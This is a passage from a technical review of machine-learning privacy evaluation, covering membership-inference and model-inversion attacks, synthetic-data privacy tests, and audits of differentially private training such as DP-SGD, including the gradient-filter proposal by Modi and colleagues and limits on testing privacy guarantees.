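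| Model | Standard attack | Strongest of three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% |
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| AT-AT | 5.8% | 5.8% |

NegLS ranked first of the eight practical defences under the standard attack but fifth when the researchers used the strongest attack on each. Its training method suppresses the gradients that the standard attack follows, so the attack stalled while the information about faces remained in the model. Trap-MID leaked more under the changed attacks than an undefended model did under the standard one. The size of the effect varied with the data, and on a second collection of faces the score for NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%.

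The result also depended on which classifier judged the reconstructions. For a model trained to resist malicious changes to its input, the usual classifier recognised the right person in 43.0% of reconstructions, while a classifier also trained to resist such changes did so in 90.1%. For the undefended model, the usual classifier scored 82.3% and the resistant one 46.3%. Smith, Torp and Breuer don't treat either classifier as the truth. They also found that a model's resistance to malicious inputs predicts its leakage fairly well, and they call this resistance an attack-agnostic proxy. But the correlation is with the results of the attacks they ran, so it doesn't bound what a different attack could reconstruct.

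*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) reports a similar pattern for tokenizers, the vocabularies of word pieces that language models use to split text. Removing the tokens that revealed membership lowered the AUC of an unadapted attack to 0.548, but attacks adapted to the removal reached 0.694. Removing about 115,000 tokens lowered the best adapted attack to about 0.591, which is still above chance.

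### Failed attacks on split language models

In split learning, a user's device runs part of a language model and a server runs the rest. The text stays on the device, but the model's internal activations and gradients travel between the two. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, re-examined the records of four sets of experiments on such systems and found several ways an evaluation can wrongly pass a defence.

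In one set of experiments, the device hid real text among decoy rows. Attacks that used only the activations sent to the server stayed within the experiment's limit of one percentage point above guessing. But the server also receives gradients from the device, and the gradients for decoys are always exactly zero. The server could therefore separate real rows from decoys in all 4,096 batches inspected per run, and attacks that used both activations and gradients exceeded the limit. In another set, because of a programming error, the test compared each activation with the following word piece instead of the current one, so it did not measure whether the server could reconstruct the input.

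Politis and Pappas prove a short proposition about two observers, A and B, who have the same computing budget, where B sees everything that A sees. B can ignore any extra information and run any of A's attacks, so B can always do at least as well as A. But A's failure does not mean that B will fail, because B may have a better attack that uses the extra information. The same reasoning applies to a single person's attacks, since the failure of one does not usefully limit what that person could recover with another.

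A common way to estimate how much information a channel carries is to train a "critic" function to find a statistical link between the input and the output. The critic's score is a lower bound on the information. In an extreme example, the channel transmits one random byte in the clear, which is 8 bits of information, but a critic that always outputs 0 gives a score of exactly 0. A near-zero score is therefore not proof that little information leaks.

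An experiment can still produce valid findings when some of its tests are faulty. One set of experiments covered 19 configurations and required 24 probes, which are small attack models. Only four probes passed a calibration check, in which they had to detect leakage in an unprotected control and find nothing when the labels were shuffled. Those four found breaches in 13 configurations. The other six configurations failed on accuracy or on the benefit from using the server, and their privacy status was undetermined. Repairing the remaining 20 probes could only have added breaches. Politis and Pappas chose these cases after seeing the results, and all of them came from one research programme, so the counts don't show how common such errors are elsewhere.

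### Synthetic data that passed its privacy tests

Organisations that can't share real records sometimes release synthetic ones, which a model generates to have similar statistics. Many vendors and researchers check the privacy of such data using the distance to the closest record. The evaluator measures the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest training record, and does the same for real records kept out of training. In the usual test, the synthetic data passes if the 5th percentile of its distances is no smaller than that of the held-out records.

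This test checks for near-copies, so it can miss other leaks. Suppose a generator only outputs diagnoses that occur in its training data, and one patient has a diagnosis nobody else has. If that diagnosis appears in a synthetic record, the patient was in the training data, even if the synthetic record has a different age, sex and postcode and is far from every real record.

In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) measured how often the test misses real leaks. They combined three generators with three datasets and picked 100 unusual records in each of the nine combinations. For every record, they trained 1,000 shadow models, some with the record and some without. The attack counted how many synthetic records matched the target record on random subsets of its attributes. They trained a classifier to predict from these counts whether the target had been in the training data, then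 tested it on 1,000 further models.

In seven of the nine combinations, every synthetic dataset passed both the distance test and a stricter test that added two similar measures. The attack nevertheless reached an AUC of at least 0.8 for some records, and it did as well on datasets that passed as on those that failed. The risk extended beyond unusual people. In one combination that the researchers studied in full, the attack had an AUC of at least 0.6 for 20% of all training records. Synthetic data from two newer diffusion models also passed, yet attacks identified more than 10% of members without wrongly flagging any of the 200 non-members tested per model.

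Haney, Pujol and Desfontaines, in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, reached a similar conclusion after trying to build a better metric. They managed to attack every pair of dataset and generation algorithm they tried, including many that open-source tools with default settings rated as safe. They did not report how successful the attacks were, so their result is weaker evidence than the measurements from Yao and colleagues. They also found that no attack was best for all algorithms and datasets, and that a distance measure that worked well on one algorithm could fail on another. They expect a person who studies the algorithm to do better than even a well-designed automatic suite.

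Failures of the distance test don't count directly against attack suites, because the test is not an attack. Yao and colleagues recommend replacing it with membership inference attacks, which they describe as a rigorous and comprehensive standard. "Comprehensive" is an overstatement, given how much the best attack varies between algorithms. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), a study of the synthetic data method Avatar, notes that the method's developers had also relied on distance scores, along with two metrics of their own. Distance scores remain in use, although earlier work cited in the study showed that they are poor indicators of risk.

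### How far the failures generalise

These experiments cover a biased sample of defences. Researchers tend to re-test a defence when they suspect a weakness, and a re-test that confirms a low score is harder to publish. An evaluator therefore can't use the share of broken defences in this literature to estimate how many low scores are false.

Some low leakage scores held up under stronger attacks. AT-AT, the last row in the model inversion table, leaked no more under the changed attacks, but it is an experimental tool rather than a practical defence because it deliberately makes the model easier to fool. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that training with differential privacy and strong L2 regularization, which penalises large weights, reduced leakage even for unusual records and against label-only attacks. *Cascading and Proxy Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) introduces two stronger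 attacks and finds that DP-SGD is effective against both.

How each defence works helps explain the difference. MemGuard and HAMP's scrambling leave the model's memory of a record in place and hide one trace of it, so an attacker can look for another. DP-SGD's clipping and noise limit how much the model learns from any record, which weakens many kinds of attack at once. An evaluator has more reason to trust a low score for DP-SGD than the same score for a defence that hides confidence, but this reasoning only makes the score more plausible and doesn't bound the leakage. Aerni and colleagues tested DP-SGD with LiRA on the final model because they knew of no better attack in that setting. Their proved ε was above 3,000, which is too large to be a useful guarantee, so the case for their baseline depends on a finite list of attacks, as the case for HAMP did.

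People who favour attack suites can fairly reply that finding these defences' weaknesses didn't require a supremum over all attacks. Subtracting two accuracy figures was enough to refute MemGuard's score, 18 label queries were enough to break HAMP, and a different loss function and learning rate were enough to break NegLS. On this view, the mistake was to keep the suite fixed while the defence changed, and the remedy is adaptive evaluation, in which the evaluator designs the attack after studying the defence. That would have prevented most of the failures described here, provided that evaluators also measured privacy for the most vulnerable records.

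Adaptive evaluation still depends on someone noticing how the defence can fail. Aerni and colleagues suspected that the synthetic images in data-free distillation could allow a stronger attack than LiRA. They tried to build one and failed, so it is unclear whether LiRA is already close to the best attack on that defence.

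## Privacy audits: what attacks show about training methods with a proved bound

If a defence has no proof, a low attack score means the best possible attack could score anywhere from that result to a complete leak. For a training method with differential privacy, the proof sets an upper limit on ε. A successful attack sets a lower limit, and the true ε lies between the two. A privacy audit is an experiment that produces the lower limit.

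If the lower limit from the attack is close to the upper limit from the proof, an evaluator knows the worst-case privacy loss almost exactly. If the lower limit is above the upper one, the proof or the code is wrong, apart from a small chance that the result is due to random error.

### From error rates to a bound on ε

Haghifam and colleagues credit Matthew Jagielski, Jonathan Ullman and Alina Oprea with establishing audits as a standard method in machine learning. An audit repeats the membership game many times with one deliberately conspicuous record:

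1. The auditor picks a dataset and designs a canary. Blank images and images with wrong labels are common choices.
2. The auditor trains some models on the dataset alone and an equal number on the dataset plus the canary.
3. The auditor computes a score for every model, usually its loss on the canary.
4. Using some of the models, the auditor picks the threshold that best separates the two groups, and then discards those models.
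5. On the remaining models, the auditor counts the errors. A false positive is a model without the canary that the attack flags, and a miss is a model with the canary that it doesn't flag.
6. The auditor replaces the two observed error rates with upper confidence limits, usually by the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for proportions.
7. The auditor converts these limits into a lower bound on ε.

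The last step turns the DP inequalities around. DP caps the TPR at e^ε times the FPR plus δ, so an attack with known error rates implies a minimum ε. If α is the upper limit on the FPR and β is the upper limit on the share of misses, the audited ε is the larger of

ln((1 − β − δ) / α) and ln((1 − α − δ) / β),

or 0 if both are negative.

Suppose an auditor tests 200 models trained without the canary and 200 trained with it, and the attack wrongly flags 10 of the first group and misses 60 of the second. The observed error rates of 5% and 30% would imply an ε of 2.6. At 95% confidence overall, the upper limits on those rates are about 9.0% and 36.9%, so the audited ε is only ln(0.631 / 0.090), or about 1.9.

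The confidence limits also cap the ε that an audit can report. Suppose an attack makes no errors on the 400 models. The true error rates could still be above zero. An attack with an error rate of 1.83% would give 200 correct answers in a row 2.5% of the time, because 0.9817²⁰⁰ is 0.025, so the upper limit on each error rate is 1.83%. The audited ε is then ln(0.9817 / 0.0183), or 3.98. An audit with 200 models of each kind therefore can't show that ε is above 4, even for a method that publishes the canary.

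This ceiling rises only with the logarithm of the number of models. It is 5.6 with 1,000 models of each kind and 7.9 with 10,000. Even with a perfect attack, certifying an ε of 10 would take about 81,000 models of each kind.

### Two shortcuts that raise the audited ε

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, found a way around this ceiling. DP-SGD is built from the Gaussian mechanism, whose trade-off curve has only one unknown, μ. If the auditor assumes that the method's curve has this shape, a single pair of error rates is enough to determine it:

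μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − Φ⁻¹(β).

For the perfect attack on 400 models, μ is 2.09 + 2.09 = 4.18, which converts to an ε of about 26 at a δ of 0.00001. The same results certify an ε of 4 without the Gaussian assumption and 26 with it. In a test where the true ε was known, Nasr and colleagues needed 100 million observations to match it with the general formula, but only 1,000 with the Gaussian one.

The assumption of a Gaussian curve is sound if the auditor sees the output of every noisy step and the canary takes part in every step. Modi and colleagues proved that it can fail when the method samples its batches at random or when the developer releases only the final model. For example, suppose a canary in the dataset is used in only half of the training runs. The other half proceed exactly as if it were absent, so no output can be more than twice as likely when the canary is left out of the dataset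 as when it is included. A Gaussian curve has no such limit, so a Gaussian fit gets part of the true curve wrong.

Many auditors also skip step 4 and choose the threshold on the same models they use to count errors. The threshold then partly fits the noise in those models. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting bound is not technically valid, but note that the practice is common. When Modi and colleagues used separate models for the two steps, the audited ε of ordinary DP-SGD often fell by a factor of 3 to 10. Most of the audit results below depend on at least one of these shortcuts, so they are best read as estimates of the leakage the attack found, and they are less certain than "95% confidence" suggests.

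### How close audits of DP-SGD come to the proved ε

How close the audited ε comes to the proved one depends mainly on the threat model. In 2021, Milad Nasr and a different group of co-authors showed that the two could nearly match if the attacker saw every training step and chose the whole training set. They used an empty dataset, so the model trained either on the canary or on nothing. When they switched to CIFAR-10, the audited ε was below 1 at a proved ε of 8. This left open whether the proved bound was loose for ordinary data.

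The 2023 audit settled that question for an attacker who sees every step. The canary is a made-up gradient with a single nonzero entry, which is as large as the clipping limit allows. At each step the auditor draws two batches, adds the canary gradient to one of them, adds the usual noise to both, and measures how far each result points in the canary's direction. After rescaling, this measurement is centred on 0 without the canary and on 1 with it, with the same amount of noise in both cases. Each training step provides two observations, so two training runs can replace thousands. The auditor then uses the rules for adding up DP guarantees to turn the leak per step into an estimate of the leak for the whole run.

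At a proved ε of 8, this audit gave values between 5.8 and 7.1 on four combinations of model and dataset, including one with a dataset of random pixels and labels. The general formula, which does not assume the Gaussian shape, gave values between 3.3 and 4.1. A Bayesian version of the confidence limits gave about 7 on all four. For this attacker, the proved bound is not pessimistic, and the kind of data makes little difference.

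Audits detect much less leakage when the attacker can only plant a record and look at the finished model. Nasr and colleagues trained 1,000 models with a canary image and 1,000 without, again at a proved ε of 8. The audited ε was about 1.6 for their best CIFAR-10 classifier and lower for the other three combinations. They found no leakage on the random data.

Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, narrowed this gap by changing the starting weights. The DP-SGD proof holds for any starting weights, so an auditor may choose the ones worst for privacy. The two researchers first trained a model without noise on data like the private data. The model then already fitted ordinary records well, so those records produced small gradients during private training, which made the canary, a blank image, easier to detect. On the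 MNIST handwritten digits, this halved the average clipped gradient at the first step and raised the audited ε from 3.41 to 6.48.

| Auditor's access | Source | Proved ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees every step and inserts gradients | Nasr and colleagues | 8 | 5.8 to 7.1 |
| Plants an image, sees the final model | Nasr and colleagues | 8 | about 1.6 at best |
| The same, with random starting weights | Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 10 | 3.41 (MNIST), 0.69 (CIFAR-10) |
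| The same, with worst-case starting weights | Annamalai and De Cristofaro | 10 | 6.48 (MNIST), 4.96 (CIFAR-10) |

Annamalai and De Cristofaro trained only 100 models of each kind per audit, so even a perfect attack could not have certified an ε above 3.3 without the Gaussian assumption. They used the whole dataset at every training step, which makes auditing easier, and their networks were small, reaching only about 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10. At a proved ε of 1, the same audit gave 0.08 on MNIST and 0 on CIFAR-10. They attribute these low values to the small number of models.

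A small audit can also overestimate ε. When Annamalai and De Cristofaro privately trained only the last layer of a network, the highest estimate from five repetitions was 1.37 at a proved ε of 1 and 4.28 at a proved ε of 4. Taken alone, these results would refute the proof, but Annamalai and De Cristofaro treat them as sampling variation because both are within one standard deviation of the proved values.

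Random batches, which most real training uses, are a harder case. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (Cebere, Bellet and Papernot, 2024) audits DP-SGD with attackers who can insert gradients but see only the final model. According to Modi and colleagues, these audits came close to the proved bound in some settings, but Annamalai and De Cristofaro report that a significant gap remained when batches were random. They also cite a proof that, for some loss functions, hiding the intermediate models does not lower the true ε, so no theorem covering all loss functions can close the gap by lowering the bound. A particular network on particular data may still leak much less than the bound allows.

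The table shows that someone who can watch training, such as a participant in federated learning, where devices exchange model updates, can extract nearly as much as the proof permits. For an outsider with only the final model, the true ε could be close to 2 or close to 8. The results with worst-case starting weights show that some low audit results did not mean the proved bound was loose. But they don't show that a model with random starting weights leaks as much, because Annamalai and De Cristofaro changed the starting weights.

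### Auditing with one training run

Training hundreds of models is infeasible for a large network. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) instead uses many canaries in a single run. The auditor flips a coin for each of, say, 1,000 canaries to decide whether it goes into the training data, then trains one model. The auditor ranks the canaries by loss, guesses "in" for those with the lowest loss and "out" for those with the highest, and makes no guess about the rest.

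Steinke and colleagues proved that this procedure gives a valid lower bound on ε. Under pure DP, the probability of getting at least any given number of guesses right is no higher than if each guess were independently right with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). If the auditor makes 100 guesses and 90 are right, the 95% lower limit on the success rate is about 84%, so ε must be at least ln(0.836 / 0.164), or 1.6. If all 100 are right, the bound is 3.5.

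A one-run audit can miss leaks that a traditional audit would find. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) works out the most that any one-run audit can achieve and identifies interference between canaries as the main obstacle. An extreme case is a method that outputs only whether the number of canaries in its training data is odd or even. In a traditional audit, everything except one canary stays fixed, so the output reveals that canary's membership every time. In a one-run audit, separate coin flips decide which canaries are included, so the output reveals nothing about any single canary.

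One-run audits can also miss a leak that affects very few records. If a method exposes one particular canary and hides the rest, the auditor gets only one confident guess, and one correct guess can't establish any ε above 0. Haney and colleagues had recommended one-run audits for synthetic data, but revised their article after learning that some attacks work in the traditional setting but no one-run audit can measure them.

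Several teams have worked on these limits. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats each canary's coin flip as a bit sent through a noisy channel and derives conditions under which one run is or isn't enough. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) designs canaries that interfere less with one another. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) describes an alternative game in which the trainer uses one canary from each group and the auditor guesses which one. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) follows a single training run step by step, using the same kind of one-entry gradient canary as Nasr and colleagues.

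In the best recent result, *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) reports lower bounds of 63% to 84% of the proved ε from one training run, again for an auditor who sees every step. One-run audits that rely on the final model give much weaker bounds. Modi and colleagues planted 500 mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, trained one model with a proved ε of 10, and obtained an audited ε of 0.20.

Sometimes the auditor can't plant canaries, because the model or dataset already exists. Haney and colleagues suggest sampling some records from the training data and others from held-out data with the same distribution, and using both as canaries. The auditor then can't choose the most revealing records, and in the researchers' experience this severely limits which attacks work.

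### Audits that found errors

A privacy proof applies to an algorithm as described on paper, but a developer releases the output of a program. In 2022 one team published a variant of DP-SGD called Backpropagation Clipping, with code that trained an MNIST classifier to 98.9% accuracy. The team stated a guarantee of ε = 0.21 with δ = 0.00001, about 30 times better than the state of the art.

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) tested the code. They tried mislabelled versions of 25 test images as canaries, kept the one that was easiest to detect, and added a small checkerboard pattern to its corner. They discarded the models used for this selection, chose a loss threshold with 2,000 new ones, and discarded those too. They then trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without it.

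The attack flagged 4,922 of the models with the canary and 174 of those without, a TPR of 4.9% at an FPR of 0.17%. At that FPR, an ε of 0.21 would allow a TPR of only about 0.22%. Even with confidence limits so wide that they would fail less than once in ten billion tries, the TPR was above 4.491% and the FPR below 0.274%. The audited ε was therefore at least

ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) = 2.79,

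more than ten times the stated value. The researchers trained so many models partly to get a clear figure. They estimate that 1,000 models, about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the stated ε with 99% confidence.

The code mistakenly divided the noise by the batch size of 4,096 to match an average over the batch, but the clipping step had already accounted for that average. The noise was therefore 4,096 times too small. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier implementations with very similar mistakes. The developers accepted the finding and increased the noise.

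Nasr and colleagues planted three kinds of error in their own DP-SGD code to see which audits would notice. In every case the nominal ε was 1.27:

- Clipping the average gradient instead of each record's gradient. All audits exposed this error, but the older ones gave an ε below 10, which might suggest that some privacy was left. The Gaussian audit gave more than 35.
- Drawing the noise from only 100 possible random seeds. The Gaussian audit and one older method detected this error, and two others did not. An official example for JAX, a widely used machine learning library, had contained a similar bug that reused a seed.
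- Adding too little noise. The Gaussian audit detected the error when the true ε was 1.57. The others missed it even at 2.17.

*Let's Ask Gauss* extends this kind of testing to a single run and reports finding errors that earlier one-run audits miss. One such error is calibrating the noise to half the clipping limit that the program actually uses.

The best argument for keeping attack suites is that they can catch programs that don't do what their privacy proofs assume. A bound on all attacks is worthless for such a program, and reading the ε in the documentation won't reveal the problem. The attack that refuted an ε of 0.21 was a plain loss threshold, the weakest attack in the usual suites. A suite can be incomplete and still serve this purpose, because one attack that succeeds more often than the bound allows is enough to refute the guarantee.

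An audit that fails to refute a privacy guarantee does not prove it. Tramèr and colleagues exposed an error with one chosen image, but point out that failing to expose it with that image would not have confirmed the model's privacy, because DP covers all records. An audit can also miss certain kinds of error. Nasr and colleagues tested one training step at a time and warn that such an audit would probably miss biased batch sampling.

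### The audited ε as a design target

In these uses, the audit checks a proof. In August 2026, Modi and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use, in which algorithm designers try to lower the audit result. Their motive is that DP-SGD loses accuracy because of the noise it needs for a small proved ε. They argue that if a model's true ε in realistic use is much smaller than its proved ε, developers could accept a large proved ε without much harm, and researchers should look for training methods that make the true ε as small as possible.

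They define the metric as

ε_audit(δ) = log of the largest value, over datasets D, canaries c and attacks E in the suite T, of the larger of
(Pr[M(D + c) ∈ E] − δ) / Pr[M(D) ∈ E] and (Pr[M(D) ∈ E] − δ) / Pr[M(D + c) ∈ E].

This is the formula for the true ε, except that E ranges over the attacks in a suite T instead of every possible set of outputs. Experiments also use only some datasets and canaries, which lowers the audited ε further.

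Their method for reducing the audited ε filters out records during DP-SGD training. It scores each record by the largest entry in its gradient, a sign of how strongly the record influences the model. After each pass over the data, it drops the highest-scoring records in each class for the rest of training. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it dropped five records per class per pass, or 8.3% and 10% of the training data after 100 passes. On Purchase100, a dataset of shopping records, it dropped 6.5%.

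### Why the filter leaves the proof intact

Filtering can easily invalidate a DP proof, because one person's record may affect which other records are kept. Modi and colleagues avoid this by making each record's score depend only on that record and the current model, which is already private.

Suppose one dataset has records with scores 9, 7, 5 and 3, and a second has the same records plus one with score 8. If the filter drops the two highest-scoring records from each, the first keeps 5 and 3, and the second keeps 7, 5 and 3. The filtered datasets still differ in only one record, now the one with score 7. Modi and colleagues proved in general that the filter preserves a one-record difference. The noise in the next training step hides any such difference, so the usual proof still applies with the same ε.

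The proof would fail if a score depended on the average gradient, as in some existing filters against poisoned data, because an extra record would then shift every other record's score. The proof also doesn't cover private training methods that depend on the order of the records, such as DP-FTRL.

### Results of the filter

For each test, Modi and colleagues trained 200 models with a canary and 200 without, and released only the final model from each run. The canaries were planted records, not gradients. With blank images as canaries, the filter lowered the audited ε to about 0 at almost every proved ε from 2 to 10, both on MNIST and on the larger of two CIFAR-10 networks. On MNIST at a proved ε of 10, the audited ε was 3.71 without the filter and 0 with it. A larger test with 1,000 models gave 4.01 without the filter and 0.09 with it.

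Other canaries gave similar results at a proved ε of 10:

| Canary | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, filter | MNIST, no filter | MNIST, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image altered to look like another class | 1.14 | 0.07 | 3.03 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Image built along the direction in which the data vary least | 2.93 | 0 | 3.46 | 0 |

Test accuracy usually changed by less than 1.5 percentage points. The exception was Purchase100 at a proved ε of 10, where it fell from 87.7% to 83.1%. In three configurations the audited ε rose slightly with the filter, which the researchers attributed to chance.

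These figures use both of the shortcuts described earlier, which Modi and colleagues chose because they make the filter look as bad as possible. The shortcuts also make ordinary DP-SGD look leakier than the strict procedure can show. With separate models for choosing the threshold and no Gaussian assumption, the audited ε of the smaller CIFAR-10 network at a proved ε of 10 was 0 with or without the filter. The strict audit couldn't distinguish ordinary DP-SGD from perfect privacy, so it can't show that the filter improved anything on that network.

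The results also vary between experiments. What appears to be the same filter setting on the smaller CIFAR-10 network gave an audited ε of 0, 0.36 and 0.43 in three places. Ten ways of scoring records gave values between 0 and 1.37. A designer who tries several versions and keeps the one with the lowest audited ε is therefore choosing partly on chance variation.

### The tests that Modi and colleagues ran against their own filter

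Modi and colleagues tried harder than most designers to break their own defence. They optimised a canary to stay under the filter's threshold, but the filter still removed it by the 17th of 100 passes over the data at the latest, compared with about the 6th for the original canary. The optimised canary was also less detectable than the original, and its audited ε with the filter was 0.

In the score example, the record with score 7 stays in training only if the record with score 8 is there, so dropping the canary might expose someone else. To check this, they trained 1,000 models on MNIST and looked at the loss on every other training record. None of these losses revealed the canary's presence as clearly as the canary's own loss does without the filter.

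The filter was less effective at hiding a group of canaries. When 500 mislabelled images were planted in CIFAR-10 at once, it removed about 75% of them, but the audited ε for the group fell only from 3.54 to 2.67. A group ε measures how detectable all the canaries are together, so it can exceed the proved ε for one record without violating the bound.

The filter also removes records from some groups more often than others. On a version of MNIST in which a minority of digits have an unusual colour for their class, when minorities made up 0.5% of a class, it removed every minority record but only about 1% of the majority. When minorities made up 25%, it removed 3% to 4% of them. In a medical dataset, the filter would be most likely to remove patients with rare conditions, and the model would work less well for them.

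In the tests where the filter failed, the attacker had control over gradients. In the first, the attacker planted 500 copies of a gradient just small enough to stay below the filter's threshold. The filter had no effect on the group ε, which was 27.26 with and without it.

The second was a cancellation attack. The attacker planted 500 gradients of size 1 in one direction and 600 of size 5/6 in the opposite direction. The two groups add up to zero, so they leave little trace without the filter. But the filter created a leak by removing the larger gradients, which left the smaller ones to push the model in one direction. The group ε rose from 4.43 to 27.26.

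The attack evidently separated the two sets of models almost perfectly, so the number of models largely determined both values of 27.26. If an attack makes no errors on 200 models of each kind, and the auditor allows a 5% chance of error for each limit, the Gaussian formula gives about 27.3 and the general formula gives 4.19. Without the Gaussian assumption, Modi and colleagues' figures for the cancellation attack rise from 1.76 to 4.19. The group's true ε could be much higher than 27 or somewhat lower.

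The attacker must know the filter's settings to choose the group sizes. When Modi and colleagues planted 10 gradients against 5, the filter removed them all. They also tried three ways of getting the same effect with ordinary records instead of gradients. All three failed because they couldn't control the size of each record's gradient throughout training, and the filter consistently removed only about 1% of the canaries. A developer who computes the gradients in-house and publishes only the final model can rule out the form of the attack that worked.

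### Learning to pass the suite

Modi and colleagues, who call their metric a "moving target", say that it does not guarantee privacy against all possible attacks. They defend it on three grounds. It can take the threat model into account, which the proved ε of DP-SGD does only roughly. It gives researchers a reason to invent stronger audits, because almost all audits so far have targeted ordinary DP-SGD. And if the community repeatedly fails to break a method, theorists have a reason to look for a better proof. They accept that their own results could mean either that the filter lowers the true ε or that existing audits miss some privacy leakage.

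If the audited ε turns out to be misleading, a user of the filter still has the full DP-SGD guarantee and has lost only some training data. This makes the proposal much safer than defences such as HAMP, which had no proved guarantee when its attack score turned out to be wrong.

A method can be tuned to pass the attack suite without becoming more private. This risk is unusually direct here because audits look for a planted record that is more conspicuous than the rest, and the filter removes conspicuous records. An audited ε near 0 is good evidence that the model has not retained the kind of record auditors tend to plant, but much weaker evidence about the 90% or more of the data that stays in training. Haney and colleagues require a privacy metric to be hard to game and not to assume an attacker with a fixed strategy. A privacy score based on a published list of attacks doesn't meet these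 requirements when designers optimise for it, however long the list is.

A harder test would also vary the dataset, because the definition takes the largest value over datasets as well as canaries. The filter can drop only a fixed number of records per pass, so an auditor could fill the dataset with decoys that are more conspicuous than the target, so that the filter drops them instead of the target. The decoys would be there whether or not the target was, so this would be an ordinary one-record audit, with no need to insert gradients or use a group ε. An attack that uses the weights as well as the loss would test the other assumption behind the low scores.

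New attacks of this kind would raise the audited ε, as Modi and colleagues intend, but too late for a model that a hospital has already released.

An audited ε is more useful alongside the proved ε than in place of it, and when the attacks, threat model, number of models and statistical shortcuts are stated. A large audited ε is a warning, and one above the proved ε means there is an error somewhere. If a filtered model has a proved ε of 10 and an audited ε of 0, only the proof limits what future attacks could find. If the method's trade-off curve is close to Gaussian, μ is about 2, and the best attack could identify up to 14% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

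## Attempts to compute or approximate the worst case over attacks

If evaluators could calculate the worst case over attacks, they would need neither an attack suite nor a proved bound. The calculation takes only a few additions for a method with four possible outputs, but it is infeasible for a neural network, and several theorems limit how well any substitute can work.

### From four outputs to a neural network

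The worst case over attacks is a property of a training method, not of one trained model. Aubinais and colleagues point out that for a single trained model and its particular training set, the best possible attack is always perfect, because it can store a list of the training records and flag any record on the list without looking at the model. The worst case is meaningful only if the training data vary between runs, so that no fixed list is always right. An evaluator must therefore train the model many times.

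Trying every attack is infeasible even for a very small model. The four-output method had only 16 deterministic attacks, but a model with a single 32-bit weight has about 4.3 billion possible outputs, and the number of deterministic attacks is 2 raised to that power. An evaluator who knows P and Q can avoid this search by using the Neyman–Pearson test, but for a neural network the only way to learn about P and Q is to retrain it.

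Modi and colleagues define the true ε over all pairs of datasets, so an exact calculation for one pair would give only a lower bound on it.

The calculation does work when the output is a single number. Askin, Dette and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting*, estimate the whole trade-off curve as follows:

1. Run the method many times on each of two neighbouring datasets.
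2. Smooth each set of outputs into a density curve, which works like a histogram without hard edges.
3. Divide one curve by the other to estimate the likelihood ratio at every possible output.
4. Flag the outputs whose ratio exceeds a threshold, and read off the two error rates. Add a little random noise to the threshold, so that outputs exactly at the threshold cause no trouble.
5. Repeat the fourth step for many thresholds to trace the curve.

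The estimate provably converges to the true curve as the number of runs grows. It was tested on a toy version of DP-SGD that trains one weight on ten records for ten steps. With 100,000 runs, the estimate took about a minute on an ordinary computer. The two datasets were picked by hand, one with ten zeros and the other with nine zeros and a one.

To check a stated curve, they add a second method with an explicit margin of error, but it does not scale because the margin requires too many runs. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, their formula requires about 200 million runs if the output is one number and about 7 × 10²⁰ if it is ten numbers. The formula is conservative, so fewer runs might be enough, but the requirement grows roughly 24-fold with each number added to the output.

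Auditors reduce the output to one number, such as the loss on a canary. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* also estimates the two densities from samples, or assumes that both are Gaussian with the same variance, so that only their means matter. The result can come close to the best attack on that one number, but it is still a lower bound on what an attacker who sees the whole model can achieve, because the reduction discards everything else in the output.

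Having a formula for the optimal attack doesn't remove the need for retraining either. Closely approximating the exact rule from Lassila and colleagues would require training a million shadow models for 1,000 targets, with 10 guesses per target about the rest of the training data and 100 models per guess.

### Testing a guarantee from outputs alone

One approach is to test whether the supremum stays within a stated limit, without calculating the supremum itself. In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) asked how many runs of a method this takes if the tester can choose the datasets but sees only the outputs. The tester must accept a method that meets the guarantee and reject one that misses it by more than a margin α, each with probability at least 2/3.

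Provably, no finite number of runs is enough to verify pure DP, because a violation may appear only in very rare outputs. Suppose one method prints a warning once in a billion runs if the target is in the data and once in two billion runs otherwise. The probabilities differ by a factor of 2, so ε is 0.69. A second method prints the warning once in a billion runs with the target and once in a billion billion runs without it, so its ε is 20.7. A tester who runs each method a million times will almost certainly never see the warning, so they can't tell the methods apart. A tester with more runs would face the same problem with a rarer warning.

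*On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* (2022) extends this result to testers who only have to disprove the guarantee. No procedure can reliably expose every false claim of pure DP, and none can estimate ε without some assumption about the method. An audit can still expose particular false claims, as one by Tramèr and colleagues did.

A δ above zero lets the tester ignore sufficiently rare events, which makes testing possible, but it takes many runs. Gilbert and McMillan proved that if the method has n possible outputs, the number of runs must be at least roughly n, and also at least about 1/α², where α is the error in δ that the tester will tolerate. If α is as small as a typical δ of 0.00001, the second requirement is ten billion runs, which would take more than 300 years on one machine at one second per run.

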